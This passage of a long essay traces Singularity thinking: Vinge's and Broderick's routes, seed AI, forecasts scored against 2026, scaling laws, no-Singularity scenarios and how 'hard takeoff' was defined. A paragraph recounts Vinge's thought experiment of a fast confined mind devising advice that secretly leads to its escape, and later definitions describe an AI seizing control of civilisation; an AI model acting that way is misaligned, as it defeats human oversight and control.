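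If Metaman counts as a superhuman mind, though, one existed before anybody built a computer. In 2005, Vinge similarly called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". The network route therefore needs a threshold that separates a future superhuman intelligence from present civilisation, and neither Stock nor Vinge gave one.

Vinge seems to have recognised the problem. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces his five scenarios of 2008: AI, intelligence amplification through interfaces, biomedical improvement, the Internet, and "Digital Gaia", his new name for the network of embedded processors. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he considered the Internet scenario the most likely to leave people arguing about whether the Singularity had happened. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wondered whether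 some general intelligence already existed unnoticed on Google's servers. He had asked Google's Peter Norvig in 2007 whether the company had seen any unexpected behaviour emerge in its network, and Norvig said it had not.

In the Digital Gaia scenario, sensors, motors and processors in ordinary objects would together form something smarter than people and quite unlike them. This would be harder to overlook, because the everyday world itself would seem to be awake. Vinge's notes for a 2010 talk, also called *The Technological Singularity*, describe this route as clear and credible. They no longer list biology as a separate route.

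### Broderick's branches

Broderick called the Singularity "the Spike", and his essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000) sorts possible futures into lettered branches. In branch A, no Spike comes. In branch B, research already under way leads to a Spike by one of six paths, and in branch C, people bring it about deliberately.

| Route | How it is supposed to work | Vinge's lists | Broderick's branch |
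|---|---|---|---|
| AI | More computing power yields a human-level machine, then a superhuman one | 1993, 2005, 2008, 2010 | B i |
| Augmentation by computer | Interfaces or implants extend a person's own abilities | 1993, 2005, 2008, 2010 | B ii |
| Uploading | Neuroscience and computing together allow a brain to run as software | No separate entry | B iii |
| People joined by networks | The Internet lets groups combine their intelligence | 1993, 2005, 2008, 2010 | B iv |
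| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines lead to factories that build with molecules | No separate entry | B v |
| Biology | Genetics leads to longer lives and then to enhanced people | 1993, 2005, 2008 | B vi |
| Embedded processors | Networked objects together become superhuman | 2005, 2008, 2010 | No separate entry |
| Deliberate construction | A project writes an AI that improves itself | No separate entry | C |

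Broderick's network route is more modest than Vinge's. It involves individuals and small groups becoming more effective by working together online, and does not require the network itself to become an intelligent entity.

Nanotechnology and genetics do not produce a superhuman mind by themselves. A molecular factory could make abundant goods without making anyone more intelligent, and genetics might only lengthen lives. They are included because they could help the other branches. Nanotechnology might supply the brain-scanning instruments that uploading needs and far faster computers for AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document (Yudkowsky, 2000), proposed designing a "brute-force" AI in advance, so that it could run as soon as molecular computers existed. If that failed, people might attach molecular devices to their own neurons and become intelligent enough to write the AI themselves.

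A superhuman AI could in turn work out how to build molecular machines or upload a brain, and a fast upload could do AI research. Vinge expected the Singularity to come from some combination of his routes. The first route to succeed would probably open several of the others, so the lists are best read as possible starting points.

Unlike the other branches, Branch C is defined by somebody intending the result, though it uses the same technology as B i. The difference matters mainly for predicting the date. If the Spike is a by-product of general progress, a forecaster can extend the trends in hardware and neuroscience, but if it depends on a project, the date also depends on who starts the project and how much effort goes into it.

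### Faster minds and better minds

The routes also lead to different kinds of superhuman mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in some way that speed alone cannot produce.

An upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain would be weakly superhuman. It could do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, but only its thinking would speed up. A medical trial that takes five years would still take five years, which would feel like 5,000 to the upload. The upload would also have no ideas that the original person couldn't have reached with enough time and patience. A qualitatively better mind might look at the results of the same trial and immediately see how several hundred genes interact, a pattern too large for any human to hold in mind.

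To distinguish a faster mind from a more capable one, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired. He suspected that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy, merge and resize parts of themselves to suit the problem.

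Weak superhumanity, meaning human-level thought at much higher speed, could still be formidable. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to devise advice that helped the masters but also led to the prisoner's escape. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

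It is less clear that speed and quality are separate. Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world largely by examining more positions. Yudkowsky put its rate at two billion moves a second, against two for the champion, Garry Kasparov, and joked that it was therefore about one billionth as smart. (IBM's figure was nearer 200 million positions.) In chess, a large amount of crude search made up for a kind of insight that the machine lacked. Hanson's objection to the goldfish comparison also suggests that speed can make up for quality, since people who can reason abstractly may be able to reach any idea eventually. The dog example shows that speed is not enough for a mind below some threshold, but it doesn't show that humans are below another one.

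Uploading would at first produce only the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. Networks of people get more done than any member could alone, but they still depend on ideas that some member can have. AI could produce either kind because its design doesn't have to follow the human brain. This is one reason it seemed both the most promising route and the most alarming.

### Intelligence amplification or AI

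In 1993 Vinge already thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than creating AI, and by 2005 he was also recommending it as a way to keep the transition slow enough to manage. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without ever having thought about the Singularity. If their own abilities grew along with the technology, they might be able to follow events and help guide them thoughtfully. The Internet could also let very large numbers of people watch and offer advice. Vinge admitted that even these measures might not slow the transition.

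Vinge's 1993 talk suggested projects that computer scientists could begin at once. They included software that users could guide as well as get answers from, and meeting rules for networked teams that would separate members' expertise from their egos. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams. Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years good teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. Amplification was the better route for a while, but it depended on the person contributing something the machine lacked. Vinge's 2010 notes report Brin's suggestion that the computer supply the processing power and the organic brain supply the desires and goals, which would preserve a role for people whatever happened to their skills.

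The main objection to amplification is that enhanced humans would keep the aggressive habits they evolved. Vinge credited it to a friend, Mike Gannis, whose case he paraphrased in 2005. Gannis argued that evolution has left people with millions of years of "bloody baggage" that may be suicidal in present circumstances, and that designers could build a machine from scratch without it. He said that if human beings were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

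Vinge accepted everything except the last part. An informal reviewer had given him a similar warning in 1993, that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". In 2005 he responded to this concern by proposing to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and to spread the benefits to as many people as possible. In 2010 he added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly.

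Gannis's argument is a good reason to distrust enhanced people, but it does little to justify trusting machines. A machine without evolved aggression could still do enormous harm pursuing a badly chosen goal, as Bostrom's builder of park benches would. People at least have some concern for other people, and we know their faults, whereas a machine's faults would depend on how well its designers did their work. The argument also depends on the machine inheriting nothing from us, which is hardly true of a system that learns from human writing.

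Yudkowsky preferred AI for a more urgent reason. He expected molecular weapons to destroy humanity unless a superhuman mind arrived first, and he thought researchers could speed up AI much more easily than uploading or enhancement. He argued that even if minds of human origin were likely to be nicer, sabotaging AI projects for that reason would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and raise the risk of a war fought with molecular weapons. His conclusion follows if the race with nanotechnology is real, but without that deadline it would make sense to wait for a safer route.

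### Seed AI

In a November 1999 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky said he had invented the term "seed AI". Broderick took the argument for branch C from Yudkowsky's web documents.

Broderick reports an argument that people can print out a program and check it line by line, while a brain grows from genetic recipes and chemical gradients and has no such listing. A person of great ability therefore cannot redesign the source of that ability, but a machine of the same ability perhaps could, and each redesign would make it better at redesigning. Slow hardware would only delay the process, since the machine could improve its software first and design better hardware later. The date of the Singularity would then depend mostly on how much effort people put into writing and debugging the original program.

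The weak point is the requirement that a seed AI understand its own code. Rob Harris, another subscriber, asked in 1999 how anyone would make a program understand something, and Yudkowsky referred him to a section of a design document. It is possible to read every line of a large program without knowing why it behaves as it does. Reaching human-level ability also would not by itself lead to runaway improvement, because a machine as able as one AI researcher would at first add only one researcher to the field, unless it also ran much faster or in many copies.

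Under Yudkowsky's plan for reaching superhuman intelligence, volunteers would develop the core design in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Early versions would serve as tools for finding bugs and cutting the cost of software, and an industry would then grow up around them and improve them. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he dropped the industry and the volunteers from the plan in favour of a small private team.

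Yudkowsky's main evidence that such a machine was possible was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design. He considered it the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind. He thought a successor would take a tremendous amount of brilliant design, and that a few simple principles would not be enough, even when combined with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. Two years later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described the mind as a complicated system of specialised processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

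### The dates and how they fared

The writers predicted dates for different milestones, including computers with the raw power of a brain, machines with minds equal to ours, and superhuman intelligence. Reaching one of these does not mean reaching the next, and many arguments about who was right come from confusing them. Peter Cochrane's predicted dates, made when he was head of research at British Telecom, and Moravec's dates for human-level machines are taken from Broderick's essay.

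| Author | Date | What was due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2005–2010 | Target for completing a seed AI | Missed |
| Cochrane | 2016 | A machine to match the human brain | Too early for a general mind |
| Kurzweil | 2019 | The brain's computing power for $1,000 | Missed on his estimate of the brain, close on Moravec's |
| Yudkowsky | 2020 | AI, if progress continued at the rate of 2000 | Too early, probably by only a few years |
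| Moravec | 2020s | The brain's computing power in cheap machines | Roughly on schedule |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Machines that pass for human in conversation | Met early in short tests |
| Vinge | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open, and already true in some fields |
| Bostrom | By about 2033 | Superhuman AI | Open |
| Moravec | 2039 | Human-level machines | Open; reasoning is ahead of schedule |

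The hardware forecasts were the most accurate. Moravec (1998) based his date in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* on past trends. Grace (2015) compared the trend with real prices and found that computing cost about $3 for each billion operations a second, while Moravec's trend implied about $1. A threefold error after 18 years is small for a quantity that has been growing exponentially.

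How much computing a brain needs was always the less certain half of the calculation. Moravec's first figure, in 1974, was about a trillion operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed, he recalls that this seemed horribly pessimistic at a time when AI researchers had machines capable of a million. By the late 1990s his estimate was 100 trillion, while Kurzweil preferred 20,000 trillion. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 could perform about 13 trillion, which falls short of Moravec's later estimate by a factor of about eight and of Kurzweil's by a factor of about 1,500.

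Kurzweil's predicted date for machine conversation looks better. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges mistook GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's own bet on 2029 requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test because they give judges many more chances to notice something odd.

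Yudkowsky's two entries show why a target should not be scored as a forecast. He chose 2005 to 2010 because he thought AI had to come by then to arrive before nanotechnology, and he said it was not the most likely date. He separately estimated when each technology would arrive at the rate of progress at the time, if none of the others came first to help it. He gave 2015 for adults reengineered to be more rational, 2020 for both AI and headbands that join a mind to a computer, and 2040 for uploading. He later disowned everything he had written before 2002, but the dates remain a useful comparison because one person made them all at the same time. AI came within a few years of its date, whereas no headband or implant yet makes a healthy person cleverer. Implants have let some paralysed people type and speak, which is about what Vinge expected from a slow connection.

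Vinge reaffirmed his window in 2008, provided that no catastrophe intervened, and again in 2010. It has four years left. The best AI systems of late 2026 outperform nearly all specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, and each can run in thousands of copies. They also fail at some tasks that most people find easy, and the companies that build them still need human researchers. Good's definition requires a machine to beat people at every intellectual activity, and by that standard superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived. Someone who requires only superhuman ability in important fields could say that it has, well inside the window. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) set a similar limit, the first third of the century, and whether its prediction has come true also depends on the definition.

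### The route AI took

These systems came from AI, the first entry on both Vinge's and Broderick's lists. Developers train a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it further on people's judgments of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. None of Vinge's lists or Broderick's branches includes learning a mind's abilities from text.

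Some of the writers came close to predicting parts of what happened. Moravec argued that the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly researchers get faster computers, which fits what happened better than anything in the plans for seed AI. Vinge was right that success would need hardware well beyond the brain's. By 2025, more than one company had a training cluster of 100,000 leading chips, which performs around a million times as many operations a second as Moravec estimated for a brain. Bostrom's 1998 paper came closest on software. It proposed a large neural network, organised like the brain, that would learn from a rich supply of experience, but the experience was to come from cameras, microphones and touch sensors.

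Yudkowsky had explicitly rejected a recipe of simple principles with plenty of hardware and knowledge, which roughly describes how language models work. Their abilities are encoded in billions of numbers that were set by training and that no person wrote. Anyone with access can list these numbers, as the argument for seed AI requires, but neither the developers nor the model can read most of them as a design, which weakens the argument. However, Yudkowsky also called source code the natural domain of AI and expected the first profitable systems to help programmers. Programming has become one of the things AI does best, so models can speed up the work of building their successors without understanding themselves.

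The outcome also drew on the network route, because the machines learned from the stored writing of millions of people, which Stock called Metaman's memory. Vinge had expected the Internet to matter because it connected living people, but the writing it preserved turned out to matter at least as much.

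## Scenarios in which no Singularity happens

In 1998, Vinge ranked "no Singularity" second among the possible outcomes. He and Broderick both described what such a future might look like. Broderick covered more possibilities, while Vinge concentrated on the failure of software, explaining how it could happen and what signs to look for.

### Broderick's branch A

The first scenario in Broderick's branch A, in which no Spike comes, is catastrophe. His examples were nuclear war, damage to the climate and the ozone layer, and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. To prevent a Spike, the disaster would have to come before superhuman intelligence does and be bad enough that the survivors never resume the research.

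Even if humanity avoids catastrophe, AI could turn out to be much harder to build than Moravec and Kurzweil believed. Nanotechnology might get no further than microscopic mechanical parts, or governments might suppress assemblers and imprison their inventors. Broderick saw two versions of the steady future that would follow. In the first, nothing much changes again. He thought most people assume this from day to day, but called it an illusion because some people then alive had lived through the whole change from farming to electronics. In the second, things change slowly as the global market reaches the last villages and population levels off at about ten billion, after which everyone lives modestly and sustainably. This version assumes that the important inventions already exist and only have to spread.

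Broderick also considered a stall, in which computers reach human-level intelligence and go no further. He found environmental decline more plausible. In this scenario, poorer countries catch up with rich ones by burning dirty coal and driving a billion more cars before cleaner industry is ready. This could make life miserable for decades, but it is a weak reason to expect no Singularity. Most of the relevant work happens in a few laboratories and chip factories, which could keep running in a badly damaged world.

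### Vinge's four futures for hardware

Vinge (2005) told the USENIX conference that exponential growth can end in collapse, level off, or continue long enough to matter. He built a scenario on each possibility.

In "The Machines Stop", computing collapses. Vinge doubted that bad software could cause this as long as people used a variety of programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because nearly everything now depends on them and many of the parts are identical. An electromagnetic pulse was the obvious threat, but he thought the danger was more general. People readily ignore a catastrophic risk they cannot quantify if taking it keeps bringing greater rewards. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilisation, although they would save few lives.

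In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, either because engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage complexity beyond some limit. Programming becomes a choice between digging through old code and reinventing it. Vinge had set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years into such a future.

The third scenario, continued growth, leads to the Singularity. A fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", does not depend on any one of the hardware curves, because it needs only a few more years of better hardware. It also needs what Vinge called spectacular and malignant improvements in software. It could happen with or without a Singularity.

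### The logarithmic rule

Vinge proposed a rule for the levelling-off scenario and presented it as Murphy's answer to Moore's law. Under this rule, the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows in direct proportion to the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness, meaning speed, memory and bandwidth.

Suppose the effectiveness that software can reach is k times the base-10 logarithm of the computer's speed in operations per second. At a billion (10⁹) operations per second, software can reach an effectiveness of 9k. A millionfold gain in speed raises this to 15k, an improvement of only two thirds, and another millionfold gain raises it to 21k, a further 40%. Doubling the original effectiveness requires hardware a billion times faster, which takes 45 to 60 years at the pace of Moore's law.

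These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we count operations per hour instead of per second, the first millionfold gain improves effectiveness by 48% instead of 67%. Under the rule, every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same amount, k, to effectiveness, whatever the units.

The rule by itself still allows a Singularity. If hardware keeps doubling every two years, effectiveness rises linearly and eventually reaches any threshold. If a human-level mind needed an effectiveness of 12k, a thousandfold gain in hardware would be enough. If it needed 30k, hardware would have to double about 70 times, which would take 140 years and probably exceed what physics allows. Nobody knew where the threshold was. Vinge's scenario therefore needs a further step, in which software becomes too weak to help design the next generation of hardware and Moore's law fails as well.

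Researchers have measured a similar relationship in modern AI. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C can stand for computing power, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was added, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. For language models, α is typically between 0.05 and 0.10, according to *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), so halving that remainder takes between 1,024 and about a million times the resources.

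| Gain in hardware | Vinge's effectiveness, starting from 10⁹ operations a second | Loss above the floor, α = 0.10 | Loss above the floor, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.11 times | 79% of the original | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 1.33 times | 50% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.67 times | 25% | 50% |

Under both rules, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the hardware by a constant factor. The rules are the same if "effectiveness" means the negative logarithm of the loss above the floor. The scaling law is a little less favorable if improvement is measured in plain units of loss, because each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by less than the one before.

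However, a small fall in loss can make a model far more useful. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next word or word fragment (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the company's losses on a fixed set of text as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back, the typical probability rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5, which often failed at school algebra, to 47% for the latest of the three. Vinge never defined effectiveness, so his rule could be right about prediction and still badly wrong about what software can do.

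Sceptics reply that usefulness follows the same curve. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that, for the most advanced models, each tenfold increase in computing adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. But scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, so the small gains reflect the limits of the test as much as those of the models.

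Each scaling law also describes only one method, and methods change. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect this stage at all.

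Loss has not followed a smooth curve either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Even if so, better methods caused much of the improvement, and a rule about hardware doesn't account for them.

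Vinge's link between software and hardware has held up better than his formula. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress can continue despite diminishing returns only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling in efficiency, and that nobody has established how often they will. Some software advances also depend on hardware. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. With such techniques, each addition to hardware yields more than Vinge's rule allows, but a halt in hardware growth would also slow software progress.

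### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge returned to the subject in February 2007, at a seminar on long-term thinking held by the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. He still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe. But it would make long-term planning impractical, so in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) he assumed that it never came and that nobody invented faster-than-light travel.

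In one scenario, people never work out how to write the software for a mind. Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that their sponsors have to abandon them. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers sometimes let two collide. Buyers lose interest in faster machines that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate. By 2040, the world has superb entertainment and enormous databases but no strong AI or assemblers, and elderly technology enthusiasts are asking what happened to the Singularity.

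Vinge saw some comfort in the prospect of no Singularity. He quoted a law, which he credited to Steve Edelson, that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. If progress slowed, people might have time to catch up.

He then sketched three long histories on a graph of human population against the power of the largest single energy source people controlled. In the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the curve begins with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes a billion people and one megawatt in the age of steam, and reaches 13 gigawatts by the time of the talk.

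- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation under mutually assured destruction, or MAD. One "bad afternoon" sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and it slowly dies out. Vinge thought people worried so much about nuclear terrorism that they had forgotten how narrowly they got through the years from 1970 to 1990.
- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully to about three billion, and education, hope and good communication make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Vinge recommended research into longer, healthier lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care about that time.
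- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters and recoveries follow one another for tens of thousands of years. The heroes are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. Vinge considered this the most probable of the three, while admitting that we know almost nothing about such cycles except that the worst could kill everyone.

His main recommendation was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would protect humanity against a single disaster and give it more than one history to learn from. He urged people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that didn't first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

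The Golden Age and the Wheel of Time both need the failure of software to last. A civilisation with thousands of peaceful years ahead of it would have thousands of years to try again, and one that kept recovering its old technology would keep reaching the same starting point. Vinge half conceded this when he said that even without the Singularity, our species would probably become something greater at some point. The two scenarios are therefore easier to believe as a long delay than as a permanent absence. (A permanent one would be what Bostrom called a crunch.)

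### Checking the symptoms

In his September 2005 talk, Vinge named three symptoms of this kind of failure: large software projects fail, demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law, and software becomes too poor to support radical hardware research.

Large projects still fail. The 2007 summary mentions the FBI, air traffic control and the American tax agency. The FBI abandoned its case-file system in 2005 and had a working replacement by 2012. The tax agency still relies on taxpayer software from the 1960s. In 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control after an earlier programme had fallen well short. But Vinge recognised in 1998 that such failures are also to be expected on the way to a Singularity.

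In 2007 he described a more telling version of this symptom, the failure of projects that try to exploit growing hardware. OpenAI seemed to show it for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the company's basic training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Anyone who looked only at basic training in late 2025 could reasonably have suspected a limit. But reinforcement learning was improving the models throughout that period, and basic training also began to improve again in 2026.

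Demand for hardware is clearly not weak. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion, 62% more than a year before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because customers are buying chips partly for uses they expect to find later. In Vinge's account, demand falls only after the software has disappointed people, so weak demand would be a late symptom.

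Software also does more for hardware research than it did in 2005. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had adopted the change for a forthcoming AI chip. The contribution is small, but it is the opposite of what would happen in Vinge's scenario. AI helps more with AI research, where *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) estimates a speed-up of about twofold.

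In an earlier version of the scenario, from 1993, Vinge wrote that if brains were far more powerful than most people thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing in the middle of that decade, but the cause was heat. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors to work in parallel, which suits neural networks well.

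People who look for symptoms of a Singularity too early can also draw the wrong conclusion. In a 2013 essay for Edge, the novelist Bruce Sterling looked for signs of one and concluded, "All the symptoms are absent." A year earlier, a neural network trained on two graphics cards had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which began the line of work that led to today's models.

### A stall at human level

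In the stall scenario, unlike the others, AI reaches human level but goes no further. Broderick gave two reasons to take it seriously. Engineers might meet some barrier to smaller parts, denser connections or more elegant code. Natural selection has also produced no superintelligent humans in the last 100,000 years, so perhaps brains have a structural limit. AI researchers could reach human level through the easier advances and then find no way to go higher, even with the machines' help.

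He noted that experts expected to get around the engineering barrier with quantum computers or nanoscale processors. The argument from evolution is weaker than it seems, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a machine. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws more than 100 megawatts, enough to run five million brains. A machine that stalled at human level could also run faster than a person and in many copies, so for no Singularity to happen, the speed and number of machines would have to be limited as well as the quality of their thinking.

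Mathematics is the best place to look for a stall, because people can define human level there fairly precisely. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians grasp truths no algorithm can reach, and Vinge cited his argument in 1993 as a possible obstacle. But AI passed through the human range in mathematics without a visible pause. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that dozens of school students matched. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that the world's best mathematicians had failed to settle.

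The result may not carry over to everything else. A computer can check many mathematical answers, so a model can learn from its successes and go beyond the human writing it was first trained on. A computer can't check in the same way which research question matters or whether a treaty is wise. Training for those tasks relies more on human examples and ratings, and a model that learns mainly to satisfy human judges could well level off near their ability. That model could still call on an AI with superhuman mathematical ability, so this partial stall would be a much stranger future than the one Broderick described.

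## Hard and soft takeoff as first defined

Most of the proposed routes to superhuman intelligence could lead to either a sudden or a gradual transition. In September 1998, after Hanson had tried to make timing the central issue of the debate, Vinge sorted possible futures by speed into three cases in a message to the Extropians list. In one, the Singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it. The other two are a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and he thought many mechanisms could produce each.

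Vinge then ranked the outcomes, starting with the most probable:

1. a very hard takeoff in fine-grained distributed systems, the small processors spread through everyday objects
2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software
3. intelligence amplification, tied with
4. Metaman, Stock's organism made of people and their networks

The ranking doesn't correspond to the three cases, because its last two entries are routes, which can be fast or slow. Vinge expected Metaman to have a very "gentle" takeoff. He thought amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive, and that it could emerge from research the public considered irrelevant. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI but didn't place it in the first four. We therefore can't tell from the message how likely he thought a soft takeoff was. He also gave no probabilities, so he could have put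 the chance of even his first choice well below 50%.

It also gives no durations. Vinge supplied them in his notes for the 2005 Accelerating Change talk. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. A transition of several months fits neither definition. His examples of soft takeoffs were Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts and Stross's *Accelerando*. For a hard takeoff he cited Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music", in which a researcher's engineered cells become intelligent and spread.

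### Where the terms came from

The idea of a very fast transition is older than the term "hard takeoff". In his 1993 talk, Vinge said the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and cited Bear's story as a picture of major changes within hours. In April 1996 another subscriber to the Extropians list, Dan Clemmensen, tried to describe the ways a Singularity could come about (Clemmensen 1996, *Paths to the Singularity*). By September Sandberg was complaining about the standard scenario, in which a workstation at MIT transcends during the night and takes over the world.

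In May 1998 Clemmensen restated the disagreement as one between a "spike" and a "swell". In the spike, one person or a few people start the transition, which takes days or weeks and produces a single superintelligence. In the swell, which Sandberg preferred, much of the research community or even all of society takes part, and the transition lasts perhaps a decade and probably produces many superintelligences.

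The word "takeoff" appeared on the list on 12 September, when Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence enhancement had "a relatively long takeoff time". Four days later, Vinge's message used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" without explaining them, so he may have expected readers to understand. The next day Yudkowsky contrasted a "Strong Singularity" with a "Soft" one, and said he couldn't think of a major technologist who knew of the strong version and preferred the soft. Hanson asked whether all these people meant the same thing by it. Three years later Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, called the hard takeoff "perhaps the most well-known model".

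Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits Yudkowsky with coining the notion of a hard takeoff and cites a blog post from 2008. Vinge had used the term in a message ten years earlier, but he may not have coined it either, since an earlier use could lie in the five years of the list that have no public archive. The economist Walt Rostow had already used the metaphor in 1956, when he described the start of industrial growth as a "take-off".

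The terms spread beyond the list. The blog post *Better word than "singularity"* proposed renaming the Singularity "The Takeoff", because people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs.

### How the definitions drifted

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as one lasting days or hours, four years before Vinge gave his figure of 100 hours. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* later extended "hard" to months and added conditions unrelated to time. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, returned to days and dropped the conditions. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA uses "fast" and "slow" instead of "hard" and "soft", and a forum answer, *What are the differences between a singularity*, gives no figure.

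| Source | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff | Other conditions for "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Days or hours | Not defined | None |
| Vinge, 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours | Years | No obvious precursors |
| LessWrong Wiki | Minutes, days or months | Years or decades | Abrupt, local and without human control |
| Sarma, 2017 | Minutes, hours or days | Many months or years | None |
| CeSIA | Perhaps days or hours | Gradual | None |
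| *What are the differences between a singularity* | Quick and sudden | Gradual | None |

The start and end of the transition also changed. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition starts from either "prehuman or human-equivalent" intelligence and ends at superintelligence or something close to it. Sarma starts it at human level. According to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, editors of the wiki entry later moved the end to the point where an AI is both superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization".

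Because of these changes, the same takeoff can be hard under one definition and soft under another. Suppose an AI takes a year to go from well below human level to human level, three days to become superintelligent, and two more years to acquire the factories and influence that would give it control of civilisation. Sarma would count three days and call the takeoff hard. Under the later wiki wording, it lasted more than two years and was soft. Under Yudkowsky's definition, it lasted either three days or a little over a year, depending on which starting point the reader picks.

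### What "hard" bundles together

In the wiki's version, a hard takeoff is fast, happens within a single local project, and is outside human control. Vinge's version adds that it comes without warning. Each of these properties can occur without the others, though writers often assume that they come together.

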